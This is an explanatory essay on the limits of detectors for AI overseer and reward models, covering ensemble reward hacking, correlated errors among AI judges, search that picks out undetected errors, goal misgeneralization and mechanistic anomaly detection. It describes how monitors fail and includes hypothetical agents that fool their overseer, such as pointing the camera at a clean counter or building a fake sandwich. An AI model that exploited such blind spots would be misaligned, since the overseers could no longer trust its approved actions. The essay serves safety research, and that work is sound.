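Kale and Dhami report accuracy gains of up to 28%, a relative gain from 33.6% to 43.1% for the Llama model. Accuracy here measures how often the model agrees with its own earlier classifications. They also tested the models on 1,000 outside questions, half of them answerable, for which the right classification is known. On these, the Llama model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged questions that were flagged correctly with the share of target questions that were flagged, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The Qwen model's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. These results are modest, because if F1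 refers to one of the two classes, as it usually does, a model that put every question in that class would score 66.7%.

During training, the models began inventing tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, because certain wordings made agreement more likely. The researchers added filters for repetition, telltale keywords and odd phrasing, but these don't check whether the majority answer is right. A model that wrongly classifies a task as feasible eight times out of eight still earns the full reward, so this training can also make it more consistent in its mistakes.

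## Why do detectors miss confident errors?

Detectors based on confidence or disagreement miss an error when the model is confident and the other models agree with it. Such errors can arise far from the training data, and an agent that searches for high scores will encounter them much more often than tests on random inputs would suggest.

### Confidence far from the data

Suppose an overseer model computes a single logit for approval, and its probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). At a distance of 1 from the centre of the training data, the logit is 2 and the probability is 88%. If the logit grows in proportion to distance, it reaches 20 at a distance of 10, where the probability is 99.9999998%. A detector that flags low confidence would rank this prediction among the safest, even though the model has no training data at that distance.

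Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from ReLU units almost always behave like this. Each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so as long as the same units are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula. The proof scales an input x up by a growing factor α:

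1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are only finitely many, αx must eventually enter a region and stay there.
2. In that region, the logit of each class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed.
3. Unless two classes tie, one of them has the largest v_k·x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence tends to 100%.

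Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help here because scaling the input by a larger α cancels it out. When Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 1.5, and a CIFAR-10 classifier at 8.1.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. Most language models also rescale their features to a roughly fixed size before the last layer, so a reward model's score can't grow without limit either. But confidence can be far too high even when inputs are bounded. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, their ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

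A distance-aware model avoids the problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training input contributes to the logits, and its contribution shrinks with distance r as exp(−γr²). Far from all the training inputs, every logit is close to zero and the classes are almost equally probable. Hein and colleagues prove that with K classes, each probability is within ε of 1/K once the nearest training input is at least this far away:

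√( ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)) / γ )

A depends on the size of the network's weights. With two verdicts, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 2.5, and beyond it the overseer model would give approval a probability between 49% and 51%. This holds only if the vase is far from the training data by the network's own measure of distance. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Gaussian-process layers are only a partial answer, because they measure distance between learned features.

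### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

If the members of an ensemble extrapolate differently, their disagreement can still reveal a confident error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this works for reward models. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds to get 25 reward models, and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately.

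On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest, with three billion parameters, identified the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They diverged when one of them chose the best of n new summaries. The average scores for the chosen summary were:

| n | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with a different pretraining seed |
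|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the model that chose the summary scored it 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did. About half of this excess also appeared in the scores from models with the same pretraining, so fine-tuning with a new seed removes only part of a model's individual error. Reinforcement learning against one reward model further reduced agreement among the reward models.

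Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, with n = 32, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences and might have shared some errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences. The ensembles also did better in PaLM 2's comparisons, but these showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

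These figures come from averaging the five scores. A more pessimistic developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, or use the lowest score. On Reddit summaries, this helped a little with the smallest models. With the largest models and different pretraining seeds, the win rate fell slightly, to 89.5% when subtracting the standard deviation and 88.3% when using the lowest score. Both methods lower a score only when the members disagree. If all five give the vase-breaking movement 9 out of 10, its score is 9 under all three methods.

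Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the human data for the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. Summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Every member rewarded these changes, so the ensemble did too.

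They argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness. The experiment tested ensembles for scoring outputs, not for triggering queries, but a developer who flagged only outputs on which the members disagreed would probably have missed many of the lists.

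Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the difficulty in two formulas. Suppose the error of each of J models is the sum of a part c that they all share and an independent part u. Then:

- Variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- Expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.25, the average of five models has an error variance of 1.05, and the models' disagreement is 0.2. With a hundred models, the error variance is still just over 1. Disagreement doesn't depend on the shared error, c, so it can be low when the error is large.

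Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the part of the error that all the models share. If every model gives the vase-breaking movement a 9, the manager's true score might be 9, or it might be 0, with every model 9 points too high. Only outside evidence, such as her own answer, can settle this. But her answers contain noise, which looks exactly like a shared error. If a second person scores independently, the developer can measure the models' errors against each person and compute the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which leaves out both people's noise.

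### Better models, more similar mistakes

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026). To save computation, a developer can attach several scoring layers to one language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with ten layers. Their scores for the same answers varied a good deal, with a median variance above 3 on each of four datasets. But all ten layers use the same features, so if the features omit the vase, none of them can account for it.

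Training several full models takes more compute than adding output layers to a shared network, but it is more informative. In a robotics experiment, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) replaced five output layers on a shared network with five separately trained networks. The ratio of error to disagreement improved by a factor of 2.0 on four test runs and 1.8 on a larger set of twenty. Even then, the spread of predictions didn't give a reliable range for the true outcome.

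A developer could instead combine AI judges from different companies, though their mistakes may be similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or an architecture.

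Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this among recent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

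When overseer models make correlated errors, disagreement between them catches fewer of those errors. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of comparisons, and the system asks a human whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent, the system would catch 92% of the first judge's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both judges are wrong on about 4.8% of comparisons, so the system catches only about 40% of the first judge's errors.

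Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The correlation between a strong and a weak judge averaged 0.07. But the weak judges were wrong about a third of the time. If a weak judge served as the second judge in the example, the system would catch about 55% of the first judge's errors and send about 35% of all comparisons to the human, compared with 6% or 7% for two strong judges.

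Shared errors hurt voting more than abstaining. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that answered only when all fifteen agreed would be wrong on at most 1.6%. That system would have to ask a human whenever any model disagreed, even the weakest one.

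AI judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The cause isn't clear. The models may share tendencies from training, but the human raters may also follow conventions missing from the instructions.

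### When an agent selects the errors

Suppose the overseer model badly overrates 1% of the movements the robot could propose, and a detector flags 99% of those. Only one possible movement in 10,000 is then both overrated and undetected. If the robot proposes a movement at random, the risk is 0.01%. But if it first considers 10,000 independent possibilities, the probability that at least one of them is overrated and undetected is

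1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The robot will propose that movement if it has the highest score, which overrated movements often do. With 1,000 possibilities the probability is 9.5%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%. The detector removes the errors it recognises, and the search then picks from the rest. A developer who tested the detector on random movements would see a 99% success rate and have no reason to expect this failure.

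The calculation may overstate the risk, because an overrated movement may still score lower than a good one, and 10,000 slight variations on one path around the counter are far from independent. Limiting the search also reduces the risk, to about 0.1% for a robot that considers only ten possibilities, but the robot may then miss better ways to make coffee.

Hein and colleagues showed that search can defeat a detector. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise images, and its confidence separated new noise from real photographs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. They then searched near each noise image for a version that raised the classifier's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUROC fell to 0.032, meaning the altered noise nearly always received higher confidence than a real photograph.

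Training on the altered noise raised the AUROC to 0.999, even against a longer search than in training. It didn't help with unfamiliar photographs. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of different kinds of objects, the AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.856 for an ordinary classifier.

Average error can be just as misleading. Afrin and Shihab prove that if an ensemble's scores have no constant bias and it picks the best of K outputs, its score overstates the chosen output's quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average. Here v limits how widely the error of the ensemble's average score can vary. Going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raises this bound by only 41%.

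But v has to account for rare errors as well as common ones. Suppose the overseer model's only error is to overrate one movement in 10,000 by 9 points. The variance of its error is 0.008, and using this as v would give a bound of 0.39 points for K = 10,000. If the robot picks an overrated movement whenever one is available, its choices are actually overrated by an average of 63% of 9, or 5.7 points. The theorem still holds, because the correct v is about 4.4. However, a developer who estimated v from a thousand random movements would probably have seen no errors.

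A reward model can also seem reliable because the agent that trained alongside it never reached the situations it scores wrongly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) built a simulated world with an inside area and an outside area, where the true reward came from staying inside. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the preference data hardly covered the outside. Some learned reward functions gave very high scores to places outside, and some new agents trained on them from scratch earned almost no true reward.

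With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The false high scores differed between models, so averaging reduced them. But in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, all the models shared the preference for lists, and averaging didn't remove it. A test in a simple world can't show which kind of error a large reward model has.

### Searching for failures before use

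A developer can also search for confident errors before the overseer model goes into use. The manager would judge what happened in imagined situations, so no vase would have to break. Whenever she found a catastrophe, the developer would add it to the training data and start again. If a search of every possible situation found no catastrophes, no real situation could cause one. But as with the memorization algorithm, there would be far too many situations for her to judge.

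Random tests can't replace the complete search, because the manager would have to judge about 30,000 random movements and find no errors to be 95% sure that the model overrates fewer than one in 10,000. Adversarial training instead uses a second AI system, which learns to produce situations where the first one fails. The developer stops when the second system can no longer find any, and hopes that none will come up in real use.

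Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to direct the search for its own errors. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they choose one of its most probable next tokens that gives a high reward while keeping the text fluent. To find good answers with low scores, they train a language model on the real preferences and choose tokens that lower the reward. They start from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margin. They then add the failures to the reward model's training data with corrected rankings and retrain it.

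The retrained model was, on average, less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, though it did slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data. The search was better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. An agent would exploit those bad answers, so the search has little advantage on the errors that matter most for an overseer model. Pathmanathan and Huang concede that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

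Some failures may be too rare for any search to find, or users may later search harder than the developer did. An intelligent agent might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating the probability of a failure without finding an example. Suppose a failure occurs only when 20 features are active together, and each is active one time in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). If they are always active together, it is 1 in 100, so the estimate depends heavily on how the features are related.

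To capture some of these relationships, the researchers start with a distribution of inputs and estimate how each layer of the network transforms it. So far, their results haven't been better than those from importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The method also needs a second model that can recognise a catastrophe from the proposed action, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build a reliable enough one.

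## Why do some novel inputs look familiar?

A confident error is even harder to catch when every part of the input is familiar. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank story, all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. The network is supposed to tell the tanks apart but measures brightness instead, so it would label a Soviet tank on a cloudy day "American". The training pictures included plenty of Soviet tanks and plenty of clouds, but never both together, and the network's rule fails on that new combination.

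The story probably isn't true. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, in which the network learned the angle of the shadows, the way the film was developed or the trees around the tanks. None of them leads to a primary source. The story likely began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, when he suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to the essay, the researchers he was questioning had built their dataset to avoid this problem. The essay accepts that such errors happen but argues that the story exaggerates them, and recommends real examples instead. Taylor and colleagues give one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs with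 remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Let t be 1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for an American one, and let b be 1 for a sunny day and −1 for a cloudy one. The training pictures are all at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A detector that checks each feature separately finds nothing odd about (1, −1), because each value occurs in half of the pictures. The Mahalanobis distance does better, because it takes into account how features vary together. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95, then:

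- A Soviet tank in sunshine has d² = 2/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 1.
- A Soviet tank under cloud has d² = 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40.

A new combination of two features is easy to find. But if each of thirty objects may or may not be on the office counter, a million training proposals cover at most 0.1% of the possible arrangements. Nearly every proposal is then a new combination, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless. The developer could check only pairs of objects. There are 435 pairs with four combinations each, so a million proposals would probably cover every combination that occurs at all regularly. But the detector would then miss a danger that requires three conditions at once, such as a kettle that is full, open and next to a laptop.

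Which combinations matter depends on the task. If the army had wanted to sort its pictures by weather, it could have used the same pictures divided into the same two groups, and the network would have classified the Soviet tank under cloud correctly. Because the training data are identical for the two tasks, no detector can determine from them which task the army intended. At best, it can detect that two rules fit the data but give different answers for the new picture.

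Taylor and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian classifier could notice this if it had a variable for the relevance of light. In a linear model, the score for "Soviet" is

w_t·t + w_b·b

where w_t and w_b are the weights of tank type and brightness. Since t and b are equal in every training picture, the data determine only the sum w_t + w_b. The score for a Soviet tank under cloud is w_t − w_b. If the weights start out independent, normally distributed and with a variance of 1, this difference still has a variance of 2 after any number of training pictures, so the classifier has reason to abstain. One labelled picture of such a tank would settle the matter. Taylor and colleagues add that having the right variables is difficult in practice.

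The learner's choice of queries also matters. A learner that sorts pictures by brightness and asks about those closest to its cut-off would show the user pictures of medium brightness. The answers would help it locate the cut-off more precisely, but it might never test whether brightness was the right thing to measure.

### Features that training discards

Suppose the network's last layer keeps only the brightness. A Soviet tank under cloud then has the same features as an American tank under cloud. Any detector that uses only those features, whether it measures distance, density or confidence, gives both pictures the same score, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the network from discarding the other information, because brightness alone is enough for zero training error. The materials networks in *MOOD* had apparently lost information about novelty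 in the same way.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced tests for studying this problem in agents. In the CoinRun test, the agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. In one of the maze tests, a mouse that had learned to reach a yellow line could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem. Both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fit the training data, and the two goals lead to different choices only after training.

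*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested in CoinRun whether a detector could identify when such an agent should ask for help. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second acted as the human supervisor and chose the first agent's action for that time step. Getting the coin earned 10 points and every other outcome earned 0. The researchers tried a range of thresholds for each detector on 1,000 levels, then compared the average reward across detectors at the same rate of asking.

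Five of the detectors had the agent ask when its action probabilities or logits suggested that it was unsure. All five did about equally well, and better than never asking. But the agent seldom asked when it reached the coin. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin and the level hadn't ended as usual. In the office example, the agent would be asking the manager about the vase after breaking it.

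The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a distance-based detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and flags inputs that land far from the centre. They applied it separately to the raw image and to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. It worked better on the features than on the images, where it did only slightly better than the action-based detectors. The researchers suspect that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the changing backgrounds and monsters.

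None of these detectors beat requesting help at random, with a fixed probability at every time step. This random rule clearly outperformed the action-based detectors and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The researchers think it succeeded because some requests came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin. Deep SVDD with features also triggered requests throughout the level, but they were not correlated with the appearance of the coin.

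To find out how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. A developer couldn't do this for situations nobody has foreseen, but it gives a standard for comparison. Both systems did far better than every detector, and better than the supervising agent on its own. The system that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that saw only the first agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

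The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, because a system could also ignore the coin if its features represented it only weakly and ledges were easier to learn from. Training a classifier to find the coin from the features would test this more directly. In either case, the detectors that use those features didn't respond to the coin.

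### A rule that ignores the situation

Plaut describes the CoinRun results of a follow-up led by Pavel Czempin, which was still under submission at the time. This time, the supervisor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat a baseline that asked at the start of a randomly chosen share of levels. Two simple methods did best. One asked when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every time step.

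Because the probability of asking for help is fixed at each step, an agent is more likely to have asked the longer it plays. If the probability is 0.5%, an agent that gets the coin after 50 steps has a 22% chance of having asked by then, while one that has missed the coin and is still playing after 500 steps has a 92% chance. Most requests therefore come on levels that are going badly, even without a detector that recognises what went wrong.

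The action probabilities worked poorly in the original study but well in the follow-up, perhaps because the follow-up used a new rule for handing over control. When an agent asks for help at the wall, a single action from the supervisor does little, but a supervisor who keeps control has time to go back for the coin.

A late request is useful in CoinRun because reaching the wrong goal does no harm. Plaut points this out and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. An overseer model with a time limit would query the manager about a robot that had spent ten minutes failing to make coffee, but not about one that broke the vase in the first ten seconds.

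Results have been disappointing outside CoinRun too. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including simple grid worlds, video games and simulated robots. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than the best possible rule.

They also propose a way to choose between such rules before use, when neither the expert nor the new tasks are available. The developer trains a deliberately weak agent on a small number of the training tasks. The weak agent then stands in for the real agent, and the real agent for the expert. A rule that lets the weak agent ask for help at the right moments may also suit the real agent. In the office, a developer could train a second overseer model on a tenth of the manager's verdicts and test when it should defer to the full model.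 This takes none of the manager's time, but the full model would be a poor stand-in for her on vases, since neither model has learned about them. The developer also needs some idea of how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks.

Changing the training data can be more effective than adding a detector. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training method, but it too relies on levels where the two goals differ. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) had no such levels during its initial training, but it kept learning on the test levels, without rewards, and reportedly came to pursue the coin. Each of these remedies needs some experience of situations where the goals differ. The overseer model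 might generalise to vases from a few verdicts about fragile objects, if the developer thinks to collect those verdicts.

### Novel images with a high likelihood

A developer might avoid the problem of discarded features by fitting a generative model to the raw inputs, since such a model has to account for everything in them. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) by training generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and applying them to photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the animals and vehicles. Models trained on house numbers didn't have this problem, and gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers.

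Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to the statistics of the two collections. House numbers have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images, but vary less around them. A simple case shows why this matters. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that

−log p(x) = ‖x‖²/2 + constant

‖x‖² is about 3,072 for a familiar image and about 1,536 for a novel image whose numbers have a variance of only 0.5. The model therefore gives the novel image a log-density 768 higher, even though it is exactly right about the familiar images.

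A model like this would almost never produce such an image. The values of ‖x‖² for familiar images have a standard deviation of about 78, so 1,536 is nearly 20 standard deviations below their mean. The density is highest near the average image, but that region is so small that samples practically never fall in it. This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low, and Nalisnick's group later proposed a test of this kind. It still misses novel inputs whose likelihood is in the usual range.

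Another explanation is that the background affects the likelihood more than the object does. Suppose that in a familiar picture, a cluttered counter takes 3,000 bits to encode and a mug takes 50. In a second picture, a bare counter takes 1,000 bits and an unfamiliar vase takes 200. The vase picture has a much higher likelihood because it takes only 1,200 bits in total, compared with 3,050. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren and colleagues (2019) therefore train a second model to capture mainly the background, and subtract its log-likelihood from that of the first. If the second model captured the background perfectly, only the 50 bits for the mug and the 200 for the vase would remain, and the vase would look less familiar than the mug. But the developer has to decide what counts as background, and for the tank pictures that would mean deciding in advance that light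 doesn't matter.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think model errors are a more plausible cause. If house numbers could never come from the source of the CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. They show that a very small error can make detection fail. Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns 0.1% of its probability to house numbers. Its average loss on familiar images rises by only 0.001, too little to notice in a loss of thousands. Suppose also that a perfect model of house numbers would give them a log-density 768 higher than familiar images usually get. The 0.1% share lowers this advantage by only 6.9, so house numbers would still look much more familiar than the images the model trained on.

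### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector can be sure to beat chance unless the developer assumes something about the novel inputs. A detector can do better on some distribution shifts only by doing worse on others. Suppose a detector flags 5% of routine proposals, which fall into 20 equally common kinds. If it flags 24% of one kind, it can flag only 4% of the other 19 on average. If the robot then moves to an office where every request is of a single kind that the detector flags 4% of the time, the distribution has shifted, but the detector raises fewer alarms than before.

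The argument assumes that some novel inputs could also have occurred in routine use. If none could, a developer who knew exactly which inputs were possible in routine use could detect novelty perfectly by flagging everything else. But a developer has to learn which inputs are routine from a limited number of examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if, given enough familiar examples, some algorithm comes close to the best result its hypothesis class allows, whatever the novel inputs turn out to be.

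When familiar and novel inputs overlap, detection is generally not learnable. The best response to an input that could be either depends on how often novel inputs take that form, and the training data contain no novel inputs. Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for many hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Such a class doesn't contain a boundary for every possible set of familiar inputs, so the best choice again depends on where the novel inputs are.

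They also find cases where detection is learnable. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, and the hypothesis class contains practically every rule. The learner can then flag whatever it hasn't seen, but like the memorization algorithm in KWIK learning, it needs far too many examples when there are many possible inputs. Other positive results restrict the distributions that familiar and novel inputs can come from.

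These theorems don't rule out useful detectors, because real changes are not arbitrary. New objects on counters are much more common than worst-case changes in the mix of routine requests. But a detector that performs well does so because its assumptions match the changes that occur, and a benchmark can confirm that match only for the changes it includes.

### Looking for novelty in the model's reasons

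The Alignment Research Center has proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks a model's reasons for an output instead of its input. Suppose the manager judges the robot's cleaning from a photograph of the counter, and the overseer model predicts her verdict from the robot's plan. In every case so far, she approved because the counter was clean. Now the robot plans to point the camera at a different counter that is already clean. It has often adjusted the camera before, so the plan looks ordinary, and the model correctly predicts that she would approve, even though the reason for her approval has changed.

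The detector would work as follows:

1. The developer collects cases where the manager's approval can be trusted, and finds an explanation of how the model arrives at "approve" in them.
2. When the model predicts approval for a new plan, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for it.
3. If it doesn't, the overseer model abstains.

Suppose a very simple model's logit for approval is the sum of two internal signals, one for a clean counter and one for a camera that points elsewhere. The camera signal was zero in all the trusted cases, so the explanation of those cases leaves it out. For the new plan, the counter signal is 0 and the camera signal is 5, so the model gives approval a probability of 99.3%. Without the camera signal, the logit is 0 and the probability is 50%. That explanation doesn't account for the prediction, so the model abstains.

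*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a model that evaluates code. Even if every training label is correct, the data don't determine whether the model learns to predict correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. These labels can differ on adversarial code. A detector of this kind might flag cases where the engineer's predicted approval no longer comes from the code being sound.

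The proposal depends on several assumptions. The model has to represent the difference between a clean counter and a moved camera, or the detector has no change to find. The trusted cases must not contain the trick. The explanation must be narrow enough to exclude the moved camera. "The model approves if either signal is high" is true of the trusted cases, but it would cover the moved camera too. Finally, somebody has to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center hopes to do this with heuristic arguments, which explain a network's behaviour without the certainty of a proof, but it has no method that works for large networks.

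Even if mechanistic anomaly detection worked, it would not help with the tanks, because it detects when a model's output has a different cause than it had in training. The network calls the Soviet tank American because the picture is dim, and dimness led to the same answer in training. The CoinRun agent's run to the wall also has the same cause as in training.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability, and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper from the center's researchers, suggests that the search for a changed reason can also be hard. In its setup, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger input, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computation, the VC dimension of the class of functions essentially determines whether the defender can succeed. Under cryptographic assumptions,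 no efficient defender works for all functions that a computer can evaluate quickly, because the attacker can scramble the function until its structure reveals nothing useful. A trained network isn't deliberately scrambled, so the result may have little bearing on ordinary overseer models.

The experiments so far have tested a simpler form of the idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to make systematic errors when it contained a name such as Bob. The detectors used statistical scores of the models' internal features to look for cases unlike the trusted ones. Some detectors separated the two kinds of prompt well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The study concludes that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that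 high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. It did not test the kind of explanations the Alignment Research Center has in mind.

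## What use is abstaining when no human can judge the action?

Abstaining helps only if it leads to something better than a guess. KWIK learning assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after abstaining, and the guarantees in Plaut and colleagues' help-seeking theorems depend on how good the mentor is. Neither framework gives the learner a way to use the reply "I can't tell" or to notice when replies are consistently wrong.

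When the overseer model queries the office manager, she may be in any of three positions:

- **She can judge the action.** The robot wants to reach past the vase, and she says no.
- **She knows that she can't judge it.** The robot wants to install new firmware on the coffee machine, and she has no idea what the firmware would do.
- **She is confidently wrong.** The robot wants to switch on the kettle with the frayed cable, which she can't see, and she says yes.

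### "I can't tell" as a verdict

If the manager can only approve or reject, she has to give a verdict on the firmware. If she picks at random, her verdicts on firmware will look just like her verdicts on second cups of coffee. If she tends to approve what she doesn't understand, the model will learn to predict approval for firmware with high confidence.

A third button, "can't tell", keeps this information. The model can then learn to predict it like any other verdict, which is different from being unsure what she would say:

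| Proposal | Approve | Reject | Can't tell | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for a mug | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Approve |
| Reach past the first vase | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Ask the manager |
| Install the tenth firmware update | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | Ask a technician, or refuse |

The model can confidently and correctly predict the manager's answer about the firmware, so asking her again would waste her time. The KWIK enumeration algorithm works with three verdicts as it does with two, and it still abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

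The third button, "can't tell", helps only if the human judge notices the limits of her own knowledge. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is supposed to write an original novel but copies an existing one, rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying. A reader who suspects plagiarism but can't find the source will answer "can't tell", but she will approve the novel if she suspects nothing.

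### When the answer makes things worse

A model that perfectly predicts the manager's approval will repeat her mistake about the kettle. Even if a novelty detector flags the proposal, her answer can make the model worse.

Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to put food in a room from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. The system might find a way to make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Suppose that two rules fit the training data, "approve if there is a sandwich" and "approve if she would see a sandwich". A KWIK learner would then do the following:

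1. The robot proposes the fake. The two rules disagree, so the learner abstains.
2. The manager sees what looks like lunch and approves.
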